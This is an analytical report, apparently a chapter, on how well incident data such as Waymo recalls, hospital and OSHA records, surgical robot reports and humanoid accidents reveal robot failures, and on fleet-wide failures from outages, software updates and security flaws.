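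The school bus failure was probably at least as frequent as the gate collisions. Waymo's whole fleet drove about 35 million miles during the period in which Austin's cameras recorded 19 violations. That is one violation every 1.9 million miles, before counting any in other cities. The failure rate in freeway construction zones should be measured against freeway miles, which Waymo's published totals don't list separately.

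The most frequent failures were not the quickest to end. Waymo changed its software within nine days of the towed truck collisions, but took almost two years to release the main fix for collisions with gates and chains. Frequency determines how soon a failure first happens, but how soon anyone acts on it depends more on whether somebody recognises it as a failure and considers it serious. A collision with a pole is obvious in a car's log, but if the car wrongly decides it may pass a bus, the log may show an uneventful drive. A robot's log may look just as uneventful when it mistakes a lit burner for an unlit one.

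Converting miles to hours allows a comparison with household robots. At 15 to 20 miles an hour, the nine million miles before the towed truck collisions took 450,000 to 600,000 hours. Today's home robots run about 45,000 autonomous hours a year on the central estimate, so they would need at least ten years to match that. The 232 million miles before the flood event took 12 to 15 million hours. A fleet of 12,000 to 15,000 household robots, each running 1,000 hours a year, would match that in one year. These figures give only a sense of scale, because driving and housework involve different hazards.

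### New places or more miles?

The six first events were spread unevenly over Waymo's driverless miles. If failures came to light simply because the cars drove more, the spread should have been fairly even. Three of the six happened in the first 19 million miles, and the next 105 million produced none that led to a recall. The school bus failure came next, and a further 103 million miles passed without another. The construction and flood failures then appeared within nine days of each other.

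Each of those long gaps ended after something changed. The school bus failure followed a software update and the start of a school year, and it came to light in Atlanta and Austin, where Waymo had started service that year. The construction failure came about five months after Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. The flood failure happened in San Antonio, one of Waymo's newer cities.

The early failures fit this explanation less well. The truck and pole collisions both happened in Phoenix, Waymo's oldest driverless market, and seem to have depended on rare coincidences rather than a new city. The pole collision may partly reflect an unfamiliar setting, though, because an alley is an unusual place to pick up a passenger.

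The filings and news reports give the city for five of the six first events. Three were in Phoenix, one was in San Antonio, and the school bus failure first drew attention in Atlanta. Cities outside Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area probably accounted for no more than about 15% of Waymo's driverless miles by June 2026. If first events followed mileage, the chance of two or more of the five falling in those newer cities would be about one in six. This weakly suggests that failures are more likely to appear first in newer cities than mileage alone would predict, but five cases are too few to be confident.

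The timing and causes of the failures are more persuasive than that calculation. More driving in sunny Phoenix could hardly have revealed how a car handles a Texas flood, and no amount of driving on city streets would test how it handles a freeway lane closure. Extra miles are most useful for finding failures that depend on a rare combination of ordinary things, such as an oddly towed truck. This is another reason to test home robots in many kinds of homes rather than for longer in a few.

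Several selection effects limit what the table can show. Waymo's fleet was growing throughout, so any failure in 2026 would have involved thousands of cars, however common it was. The rise from 444 recalled cars to 3,871 therefore doesn't show that rarer failures needed larger fleets to come to light.

A recall also depends on a decision by the company, often after discussions with NHTSA, and not every worrying event leads to one. Talk1370 reports that federal investigators are reviewing cars that drove past lowered railway crossing arms and one that went the wrong way on a university campus. NHTSA (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. None of the six recalls resulted from the railway crossings or the Santa Monica crash. The long gaps in the table might shrink if it included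 every serious event.

The failures found also depended on where people looked. Austin's school buses had cameras, and a police department reviewed the footage. A district without cameras might have had as many violations and found none. The concentration of school bus cases in Austin and Atlanta may reflect better detection as well as newer service.

The table's largest omission is the failures that haven't happened yet. If Waymo's cars have a fault that appears once in a billion miles, there was only a 24% chance of seeing it in the 271 million miles driven by June 2026. The table can include only faults that were common enough to appear by then, or that happened to appear early.

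## Would failures of home and workplace robots appear in incident data?

Most failures of home and workplace robots would not appear in incident data. When a robot injures someone badly enough to need medical care, outsiders have perhaps a 5% chance (defensible range 1% to 15%) of finding a record of the injury and being able to tell that a robot was involved. Deaths are much more likely to leave such a record, and failures that hurt nobody are much less likely to. Robotaxi crashes are an exception because a federal order requires companies to report them.

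### A burn in a kitchen

Suppose a household robot leaves a burner on and a six-year-old girl puts her hand on it. The main American source on injuries at home is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), through which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) collects emergency-department records from a sample of hospitals. The burn could drop out of the data, or lose its connection to the robot, at any of seven points:

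1. Her parents have to connect the burn to the robot. If each assumes that the other left the burner on, nobody later in the chain is likely to correct them.
2. They have to take her to an emergency department. NEISS leaves out family doctors and urgent-care clinics, and parents treat many small burns at home.
3. The hospital has to be in the sample. CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* lists 100 hospitals out of 4,723.
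4. Someone at the hospital has to write down that a robot was involved, which makes no difference to how a nurse dresses a burn.
5. The coder has to keep that detail. A stove is an obvious product to code, while the robot might appear only in the short narrative. CPSC advises researchers to search these narratives for anything that the product codes don't capture.
6. An investigator has to reach the family. CPSC selects about 7,000 of the 450,000 consumer-product cases it receives from hospitals each year for follow-up, and completes 11% of those investigations.
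7. The investigator has to find out why the burner was on. That probably requires the robot's video and sensor logs, which the maker may control.

A record may also name a robot whose behaviour had nothing to do with the injury, for example if the girl trips over one that is switched off. The National Safety Council warns in *Consumer Product Injuries* that a product named in NEISS may not have caused the injury.

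### How many injuries would NEISS need?

The NEISS sample covers about one hospital in 47, but it includes a larger share of big hospitals than of small ones. In 2023, its hospitals recorded about 382,000 cases in the product groups that CPSC lists, representing about 14.4 million nationwide, so NEISS captures about one case in 38. The chance that a case is captured ranges from about one in 8 at a children's hospital to one in 69 at a small general hospital.

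A national estimate needs many more cases than a researcher needs to notice a pattern. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) withholds an estimate from its online injury statistics if it is based on fewer than 20 sampled cases, is below 1,200 injuries nationwide or has too large a sampling error, according to its *Nonfatal Injury Data*. Twenty sampled cases correspond to about 760 injuries, so the minimum of 1,200 is harder to meet.

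The table assumes that every record mentions the robot, that each robot works 1,000 hours a year, and that robots send someone to an emergency department once per million hours of work.

| Result | Injuries treated in emergency departments | Robots in use for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three sampled cases on average | 114 | 114,000 |
| 95% chance of at least three sampled cases | 240 | 240,000 |
| Enough injuries for a published estimate, on average | 1,200 | 1.2 million |
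| 95% chance of a published estimate | at least 1,600 | at least 1.6 million |

If only half the records mention the robot, all these numbers double. If CPSC tried to investigate every robot injury in the sample and succeeded as often as it usually does, it would complete about one investigation for every 350 injuries.

In the central scenario, about 470,000 home robots are in use worldwide in 2035. Even if all of them were in the United States, they would cause about 470 of these injuries a year, too few for a published estimate. But about 12 would be in the sample, and a researcher who searched the narratives might find them.

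### A broken wrist in a warehouse

Suppose a humanoid in a warehouse swings a crate into a worker's arm and breaks her wrist. An employer has more reason to keep records than a family does, but the worker still has to report the injury and her supervisor has to pass it on. Employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, about deaths within 8 hours, and about hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes within 24 hours. A broken wrist that a doctor sets the same day is not serious enough to fall under these rules. The injury would probably lead to an insurance claim, but outsiders can rarely see those.

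At Tesla's Texas factory, a robot that handled cast aluminium car parts injured an engineer, who left a trail of blood after a colleague pressed the emergency stop. Tesla reportedly said the engineer needed no time off. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes the case because the press covered it.

Even serious robot injuries can be hard to find in incident data. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, says robot injuries have no standard codes. Researchers therefore search short written descriptions for words such as "robot" and read each result.

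In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) used keywords to search claims to Ohio's state insurance fund. They found 2,399 possible cases, and three reviewers read each one. Of these, 1,076 involved robots, about 54 a year. In 85% of the robot cases, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work.

Far fewer injuries reach OSHA's public severe-injury reports, where *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, fewer than ten a year. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly resulting in finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures.

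Comparing the two studies gives a rough estimate of the share of robot injuries that appear in OSHA's severe-injury reports. Ohio's fund insures about two-thirds of the state's workers, which implies about 80 robot injuries a year statewide. Ohio also had about 15% of American robot deaths at work between 1992 and 2017. If injuries followed the same pattern, there were around 550 a year nationwide, and fewer than 2% appeared in OSHA's reports. But Ohio's claims fell by half over the study period, and OSHA's reports leave out states that run their own safety programmes. Allowing for both, the share was probably between 2% and 5%.

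South Korea's count also seems to depend on which injuries qualify. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* gives 27 to 49 operator injuries a year in South Korea, fewer than Ohio's average, although South Korea has more robots per factory worker than any other country. Korean robots could be safer, but a narrower definition of injury or a higher threshold for counting one more likely explains most of the difference.

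None of these counts includes the hours that robots worked. Ohio's claims halved over those 20 years even as robots became more common, which looks like a clear improvement, but without the hours we can't tell how much safer each hour of work became. Better guarding, fewer people near the robots and fewer workers filing claims could all have contributed to the drop.

### Deaths are easier to find

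On 25 January 1979, a parts-retrieval robot at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed a worker. The robot kept working, and nobody found the man for 30 minutes. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins its history of robot safety with this death. But CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) described a different case as the first documented robot death in the United States, so the government's workplace safety researchers had apparently not heard of the Ford case.

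Records have improved since then, but researchers still disagree about the total. In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 robot-related deaths over 26 years in a national census of workplace deaths, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners, news reports and government files. Five of the descriptions did not contain the word "robot", so a search for that word would have missed them. The census also removes brand names, so a search for a particular model would find nothing.

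NIOSH had earlier counted 61 robot deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. The later study covered two more years but included 20 fewer deaths, presumably because of a stricter definition or different search terms.

Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, reports 27 deaths in OSHA's files between 1984 and 2013, fewer than the 32 that Layne found between 1992 and 2012 alone. A search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* also returns the case of a worker who died of natural causes.

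The descriptions can show how people died but are less useful for explaining why a robot moved. In 24 of Layne's 41 cases, someone was doing maintenance, such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a worker who adjusted a sensor in 2018, watched the robots complete two cycles, and stepped inside during the third. That description was enough to identify the danger because the robot repeated a fixed movement. If a learned policy controlled the robot, investigators would also need to know what the robot had perceived.

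These studies also appear years after the events they cover. A study of OSHA's injury data from 2022 appeared in 2024, and the study of the Ohio claims, which run through 2020, appeared in 2026. In the central scenario, the number of humanoids grows almost threefold during a two-year delay and 24-fold during a six-year delay.

### What robotaxi companies have to report

If a robotaxi injured the same girl, the company could not wait for a hospital or a family to report it. Under its Standing General Order, NHTSA requires named companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The current version dates from April 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains the thresholds for vehicles that drive themselves:

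| Deadline | Crashes that companies must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a tow truck removes a vehicle, or the crash involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user |
| 15th of the following month | less serious crashes that damage property, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or it hit another vehicle or object |

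A crash is reportable only if the automated system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. An unverified complaint or a news article is enough to start the reporting deadline, so a company can't wait to confirm what happened before reporting. NHTSA publishes the data every month, without personal details and some confidential business information. It expects about 5,425 reports of crashes involving self-driving vehicles each year.

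But companies don't have to report near-misses, because NHTSA says doing so would add to their burden. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything, the company doesn't have to report it. The order also doesn't require companies to report mileage. NHTSA describes it as an early-warning system and says it is not designed for comparing companies. Outsiders can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers mainly because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage.

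Mandatory reports can contain basic mistakes too. NHTSA says companies sometimes classified driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, or the reverse, in earlier reports. A household robot that switches between autonomous control and a remote operator could cause similar confusion.

### What robot makers have to report

Household robots have no equivalent of the Standing General Order. General product laws require makers to report some dangers, but mostly after serious harm or once someone has recognised a defect.

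| Law | What makers must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours | already applies |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | accidents that cause death or serious harm to health | without undue delay | December 2024 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | machines that present a risk | immediately | 20 January 2027 |
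| EU AI Act | serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or less in the gravest cases | originally August 2027 for AI in regulated products |
| China's consumer recall rules | products that have caused, or could cause, death, serious injury or major property loss | two working days | January 2020 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for such products until as late as August 2028. EU lawmakers have also debated whether to regulate machinery only under the Machinery Regulation, so the AI Act's incident duty may not cover every household robot.

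The most useful new rule for behavioural failures may be the Machinery Regulation's requirement that certain software-based safety systems record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. These records could help show whether a failure happened because a robot misread a burner or because a part broke. But they are meant to prove to authorities that a machine meets the rules, and the public has no general right to see them.

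American makers can know about a problem long before the public does, because CPSC generally can't publish a company's hazard report until there is a recall or some other formal step. Anyone can report a problem on CPSC's public website, but a family would do so only if they suspected the robot.

All these laws leave makers some room for judgement. Suppose a company's logs show 40 cases in which a robot left a burner on and the owner turned it off in time. An engineer might see a fire hazard that must be reported within 24 hours, while a manager might see 40 minor mistakes that a software update will fix. If the manager prevails, outsiders may never learn about these cases.

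### The stricter system for surgical robots

Surgical robots give some idea of how well mandatory reporting can work. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to the US Food and Drug Administration. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, the reports also include malfunctions that could kill or injure someone if they happened again, so the system covers some near-misses.

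For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues wrote software to search 2.9 million device reports from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports about surgical robots, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports.

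Alemzadeh and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound, despite the legal duties to report. The national database has reports of malfunctions in about 0.46% of operations, but studies at individual hospitals found them in about 3% on average. This suggests that about 15% of malfunctions reached the database.

The share reported may be even lower for failures that forced surgeons to abandon the robot and finish another way. The hospital studies found these in 0.9% of operations, while the database implies a rate below 0.05%, suggesting that only about one in 20 was reported. Both comparisons are rough, because the hospital studies probably included minor faults that nobody had to report, and some hospitals may have had unusually unreliable robots.

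Miscoding was a smaller problem. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 160 events in which a patient was hurt but the report listed the event type as a malfunction or "other". They took the number of operations from the manufacturer's investor presentations and suspected it was too high.

Reports can also become more common without an increase in danger. For surgical robots, reports of all kinds rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, while the rate of deaths and injuries stayed roughly level from 2007. The extra reports were mostly of malfunctions. Surgeons or manufacturers may have become more willing to report them, or the robots may have broken more often without hurting more patients.

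Surgical robots are better evidence about how failures get reported than about how AI fails, because a surgeon usually controls the instruments. Hardware failures made up 304 of the 546 events in Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues' (2024) *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*. A broken instrument is obvious to a surgical team, but a household robot's misjudgement may look like its owner's forgetfulness, so a similar reporting system would probably catch a smaller share of household robots' failures.

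### Humanoid incidents in 2025 and 2026

Most published incidents involving humanoids happened at shows, tests and competitions, where someone was filming. The nine below are not a complete list. People were hurt or hit in five of them, but no published investigation has traced any of the nine to what an AI system perceived or decided.

Some incidents involve robot movements that people programmed or performed. In June 2026, a humanoid in a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a young boy in the stomach. According to the AI Incident Database, the robot was probably a Unitree G1, there were no clear barriers, and the cause was not established. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy had leaned in during a spinning kick and was not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*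 (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended".

That may well be true if the robot was performing a programmed kick and could not detect a child in the way. The organisers' mistake was to let children stand within reach. Lim also describes a G1 that injured a child in March when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi.

OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements. The simplest explanation is that someone made a kicking movement while the engineer was too close to the robot. But the OECD's AI-generated summary presents the event as an example of the risk of robot malfunctions, so a count of malfunctions based on these summaries might include it.

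Two reported incidents involved a loss of balance or control. A Unitree H2-X lost part of a leg in October 2026 after a failed side flip, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree had not commented when the article appeared. In July 2025, a Unitree H1 hanging from a crane in a laboratory thrashed and brought the crane down, narrowly missing technicians, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025). The cause in each case could be a mechanical fault, badly chosen settings or a control software error, and video alone isn't enough to tell which.

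Some reported incidents may have been behavioural failures. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a humanoid that hit and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu, and an XPeng robot that fell on stage in Shenzhen. Lim mentions a robot that left its track at a competition and hit a spectator. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes another that slammed into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off sparks. Poor perception could explain all three collisions, but so could a remote operator or a faulty joint.

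Unitree's robots account for at least four of the nine incidents, and probably five. Unitree is one of the two largest makers, and its robots often perform in front of crowds who can film them on their phones, so this count doesn't show that its robots are unusually dangerous. A fair comparison would need the number of hours each company's robots spend near people, which nobody publishes.

None of the nine recorded incidents happened in a private home, but this is weak evidence that home robots are safe. Home robots work about 45,000 autonomous hours a year on the central estimate. Even if they injured someone every 10,000 hours, which would be a very high rate, there would be only four or five injuries a year. If 5% of those were reported, the most likely number of records in a year would be zero.

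### What the registers add

Independent registers make scattered reports easier to search, but they mostly depend on someone else noticing an event first. The AI Incident Database had almost 1,700 numbered incidents by autumn 2026, judging by the entries on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page. These involve all kinds of AI, including a licence-plate reader that a police officer misused.

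The Machine Record covers only commercial physical robots, including robotaxis. It normally accepts a case from the news only if two independent websites have reported it, though a single document from a court or regulator is enough. The two-website rule helps keep out rumours, but it would also exclude a kitchen fire that only one local newspaper linked to a robot.

Incident registers can add injuries from official documents years after they happened. The Machine Record added *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* in 2026, but the accident happened in February 2019. Counting cases by the date they were added could make a backlog of old accidents look like a rise in new ones.

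News coverage may also capture a smaller share of robot injuries as robots spread and injuries become more common. In 2026, a humanoid that kicked a child made international news. If millions of robots are in use in 2035, a bruise from one may be no more newsworthy than a fall from a ladder is today.

### A range for the reported share

The share of failures that appear in incident data depends mostly on how serious the harm is. The ranges below apply to records that people outside the company can analyse and recognise as involving a robot. They can also establish a behavioural cause for a smaller share.

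| Outcome | Reported share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 50% to 95% | disagreement between counts of robot deaths at work |
| Injury that needs medical care | 1% to 15%, with 5% as the central estimate | hospital sampling, workplace reports and surgical robots |
| Failure that injures nobody | probably under 1% | few duties to report and little reason for anyone else to |

For injuries, the low end assumes that NEISS is the only source, that it captures one emergency case in 38, and that fewer than half of those records mention the robot. The high end assumes that makers report injuries about as reliably as they report surgical malfunctions, which would probably require stricter rules than household products have. The central estimate is close to the upper end of the range for OSHA's severe-injury reports, because news reports, complaints and lawsuits will add some cases. The range for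 deaths is less certain for homes than for workplaces, because homes have no equivalent of the workplace death census and a fatal house fire started by a robot may destroy the evidence.

A company that keeps good logs can see far more than outsiders, who would need many more robots in use before a pattern appeared. If household robots cause one injury that needs medical care per 10 million hours of work, 63,000 robots working 1,000 hours each in a year have a 95% chance of causing at least three. For the same chance of at least three reported injuries, it would take about 420,000 robots if 15% of injuries are reported and about 1.3 million if 5% are. If only 1% are reported, it would take 6.3 million, more than all the humanoids in use in 2035 in the central scenario.

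## What if every robot fails in the same way at the same time?

A single fault that can disable a whole fleet at once may not show up in incident counts beforehand. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many machines fail together because they share software, a network or a supplier. Robotaxis have already had two large ones, in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026.

### The same average harm with almost no warning

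Imagine two fleets of 10,000 household robots. In the first, each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure each year, independently of the others. In the second, the robots only ever fail all at once, and the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 each year. Both fleets average one robot failure a year.

| | Independent failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 1 | 1 |
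| Chance of any failure in one year | 63% | 0.01% |
| Chance of any failure in ten years | over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| Time needed for a 95% chance of at least one | 3 years | 30,000 years |
| Robots that fail the first time | almost always 1 | 10,000 |

A larger fleet widens the difference. With a million robots, an independent failure would have a 95% chance of showing up within 11 days. A shared failure would still take 30,000 years to reach the same chance, and it would then affect all million robots at once. The rule of three can be applied to total robot-hours only when robots fail independently.

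Real fleets probably have both independent and shared failures. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robots averages one independent failure a year in total, and also has a 1% chance each year of every robot failing together. The shared failure then accounts for about 99% of the expected harm, but there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in ten years. Anyone who estimated the average failure rate from ten years without a shared failure would underestimate it about a hundredfold.

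The averages in the table are equal, but they understate the harm of the shared failure. A fire brigade can handle one kitchen fire a year for a very long time, but it can't handle 10,000 on the same evening.

Robots that share software fail together only when a trigger reaches many of them at once. Every robot in the stove example misjudges a burner when a dishcloth hides the knob, but this happens at different times in different kitchens, so the first case can warn the maker about the rest.

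### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply.

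This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, or about two per car. Some were unrelated to dark traffic lights, and in more than 96% of all stops the car drove on by itself. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transport authority (SFCTA), says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, presumably counting stops as cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

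According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Remote help for cars can work for years and then fail when too many cars ask at once. If a remote team can answer 80 requests a minute, it easily keeps up with 60. At 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes a car has to wait two and a half minutes for an answer. Each car may behave just as it did in a small outage, but the failure depends on how many cars ask at once, so a failure rate per mile from a smaller fleet would not predict it.

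San Francisco has since had other events that affected several Waymo cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge and blocked traffic during the holiday. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm. That was seven months after the flood that led to a recall. Stopping is probably safer than driving into deep water, but several cars that stop in the same storm can cause a traffic jam.

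### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars were affected. Police blamed a system failure and reported no injuries. If Apollo Go had a little over 1,000 cars in the city, as Caixin suggests, about a tenth of them stopped.

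ifeng's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the stoppage led to several rear-end collisions and left some passengers stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. It says the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers. That explanation is plausible but unofficial. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not published the cause or described its fixes.

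FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go's cars had driven more than 240 million kilometres with no one at the wheel by the middle of 2026. That provides a lot of evidence about ordinary driving but much weaker evidence about a cloud failure, which may have happened only once on this scale.

The consequences lasted far longer than in San Francisco. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April and restored it about four months later in only three districts, ifeng reports. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Permits had resumed by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026), so one company's failure had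 delayed permits across the industry for about three months.

Home robots that depend on a cloud service or on remote experts could fail in a similar way, and a robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil may be more dangerous than a stopped car. If each of 10,000 robots carries something hot for 15 minutes a day, then on average about 100 are doing so at any moment, with far more at dinner time.

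### How much an update resets the record

A software update can give every robot the same new fault overnight, as happened with Waymo's cars around school buses. Driving on the earlier software is still useful evidence about behaviour the update didn't change, but with a learned policy it is hard to know which behaviour that is, because retraining can alter the network that controls everything the robot does.

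The relevant record for estimating the risk of new faults is the number of earlier updates. If a company has released 60 updates and none introduced a serious fault, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on the chance that the next one will. Running the old versions for more hours doesn't lower that limit, provided that each version ran long enough to reveal its faults.

Use of the new version can then gradually rule a fault out. If d is the chance that the update introduced a fault, and the fault would cause λ failures per hour, then after n hours without such a failure:

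**odds that the fault exists = d/(1 − d) × e^(−λn)**

The chance falls from 5% to 0.1% by the time λn reaches about 4. The table shows how long that takes for 10,000 robots that each work 1,000 hours a year, if someone notices every failure.

| How often the new fault causes a failure | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 hours | 40,000 | a day and a half |
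| Once in 100,000 hours | 400,000 | two weeks |
| Once in 1 million hours | 4 million | five months |
| Once in 10 million hours | 40 million | four years |

A company that updates its robots every month would therefore replace each version before running it long enough to rule out a fault that causes one failure per million hours. Its total robot-hours would keep growing, but at most one month's worth would come from the current software.

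Companies can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a few robots first, but this reliably catches only frequent faults. A hundred robots work a total of about 3,800 hours in two weeks. That gives a 95% chance of revealing a fault only if it causes a failure at least once every 1,300 hours or so.

### Security flaws

An attacker who finds a flaw in one robot may be able to use it against every robot of that model. In April 2025, Unitree said its newer models, including its humanoids, had a more secure design, after reports of a hidden access route in one of its older robots (Axios, *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025). Five months later, researchers disclosed a different flaw in two of its humanoids and two of its robot dogs.

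IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the September flaw was in the robots' wireless set-up and could give a nearby attacker complete control. The researchers said an infected robot could infect others within range without further action from the attacker. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, gives the flaw a severity score of 7.3, which counts as high. The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped replying. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

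Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed new flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid, in August 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Laflamme used only two robots in one room to test whether an attack could spread, so nobody knows how far it would have spread among robots in real use. Unitree had already closed one of the gaps in its cloud service in July, which blocked the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it.

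These flaws are probably not unusual. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a new public database of flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby. Only about half of the 255 flaws specific to robots had a confirmed fix.

Incident counts are especially poor evidence about the risk of attacks, because an attacker may wait until there are enough robots to be worth attacking. A year without an attack may only mean that the fleet was still small.

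### Conditions the fleet has never met

If 10,000 home robots went on sale in spring, they would all go through their first cold week at about the same time, with portable heaters running and wet coats hanging over radiators. None of them would have worked in winter before, so however many hours they had worked over the summer, we couldn't use their record to put a limit on how often they fail in those conditions.

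Robotaxis face the same problem when they move to new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 cities. But Waymo can open its cities one at a time, whereas winter would reach most of a country's home robots within weeks.

### When sharing software helps

Shared software also lets the maker correct a fault in every robot at once, whereas correcting a separately trained policy would help only the robot that used it. Suppose 10,000 robots have the dishcloth fault, each works 1,000 hours a year, and the fault causes one failure per million hours. If the fault is never fixed, the fleet will leave a burner on about ten times a year. If the maker recognises the first case and fixes the fault within a month, there will be about two cases in total.

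Some security flaws can also affect many robots at once. According to Modern Robotics, a researcher found that access details from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to command others. About 674,000 machines in one cloud region appeared to support the command feature, although the researcher took control only of a vacuum bought for the test. Shark's maker fixed the flaw on its own servers in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

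Waymo also learned quickly from the power cut. Less than six weeks later, it reported that it had set up an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to tell its cars that an area had lost power.

But a quick fix requires someone to understand the failure, and software updates can spread new faults as well as fixes. Sharing software is probably a large net benefit when failures have scattered triggers, as with the dishcloth, but when the trigger is shared, the whole fleet fails before anyone can learn from it.

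### What to test before the first incident

| Cause | Warning from earlier incidents | Other ways to find or limit the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fault with scattered triggers | good, if someone recognises the first cases | detailed logs |
| Faulty update | good for frequent faults, poor for rare ones | rerunning past dangerous situations in simulation |
| Lost network or cloud service | poor | disconnecting robots on purpose; a safe response that works offline |
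| Unusual event that reaches many robots | poor, and success in small events can mislead | simulating thousands of requests for help at once |
| Security flaw | poor | paying outsiders to look for flaws; limiting what one robot can do to another |
| Conditions absent so far | none | simulation, purpose-built test homes and physical limits |

Some of these tests are cheap. A company doesn't need to wait for a blackout to find out how many requests its remote workers can handle. In a news report on LexisNexis, safety researcher Philip Koopman says that regulators should respond to a mishandled blackout by requiring proof that a company can handle an earthquake. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and that a disaster could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the streets.

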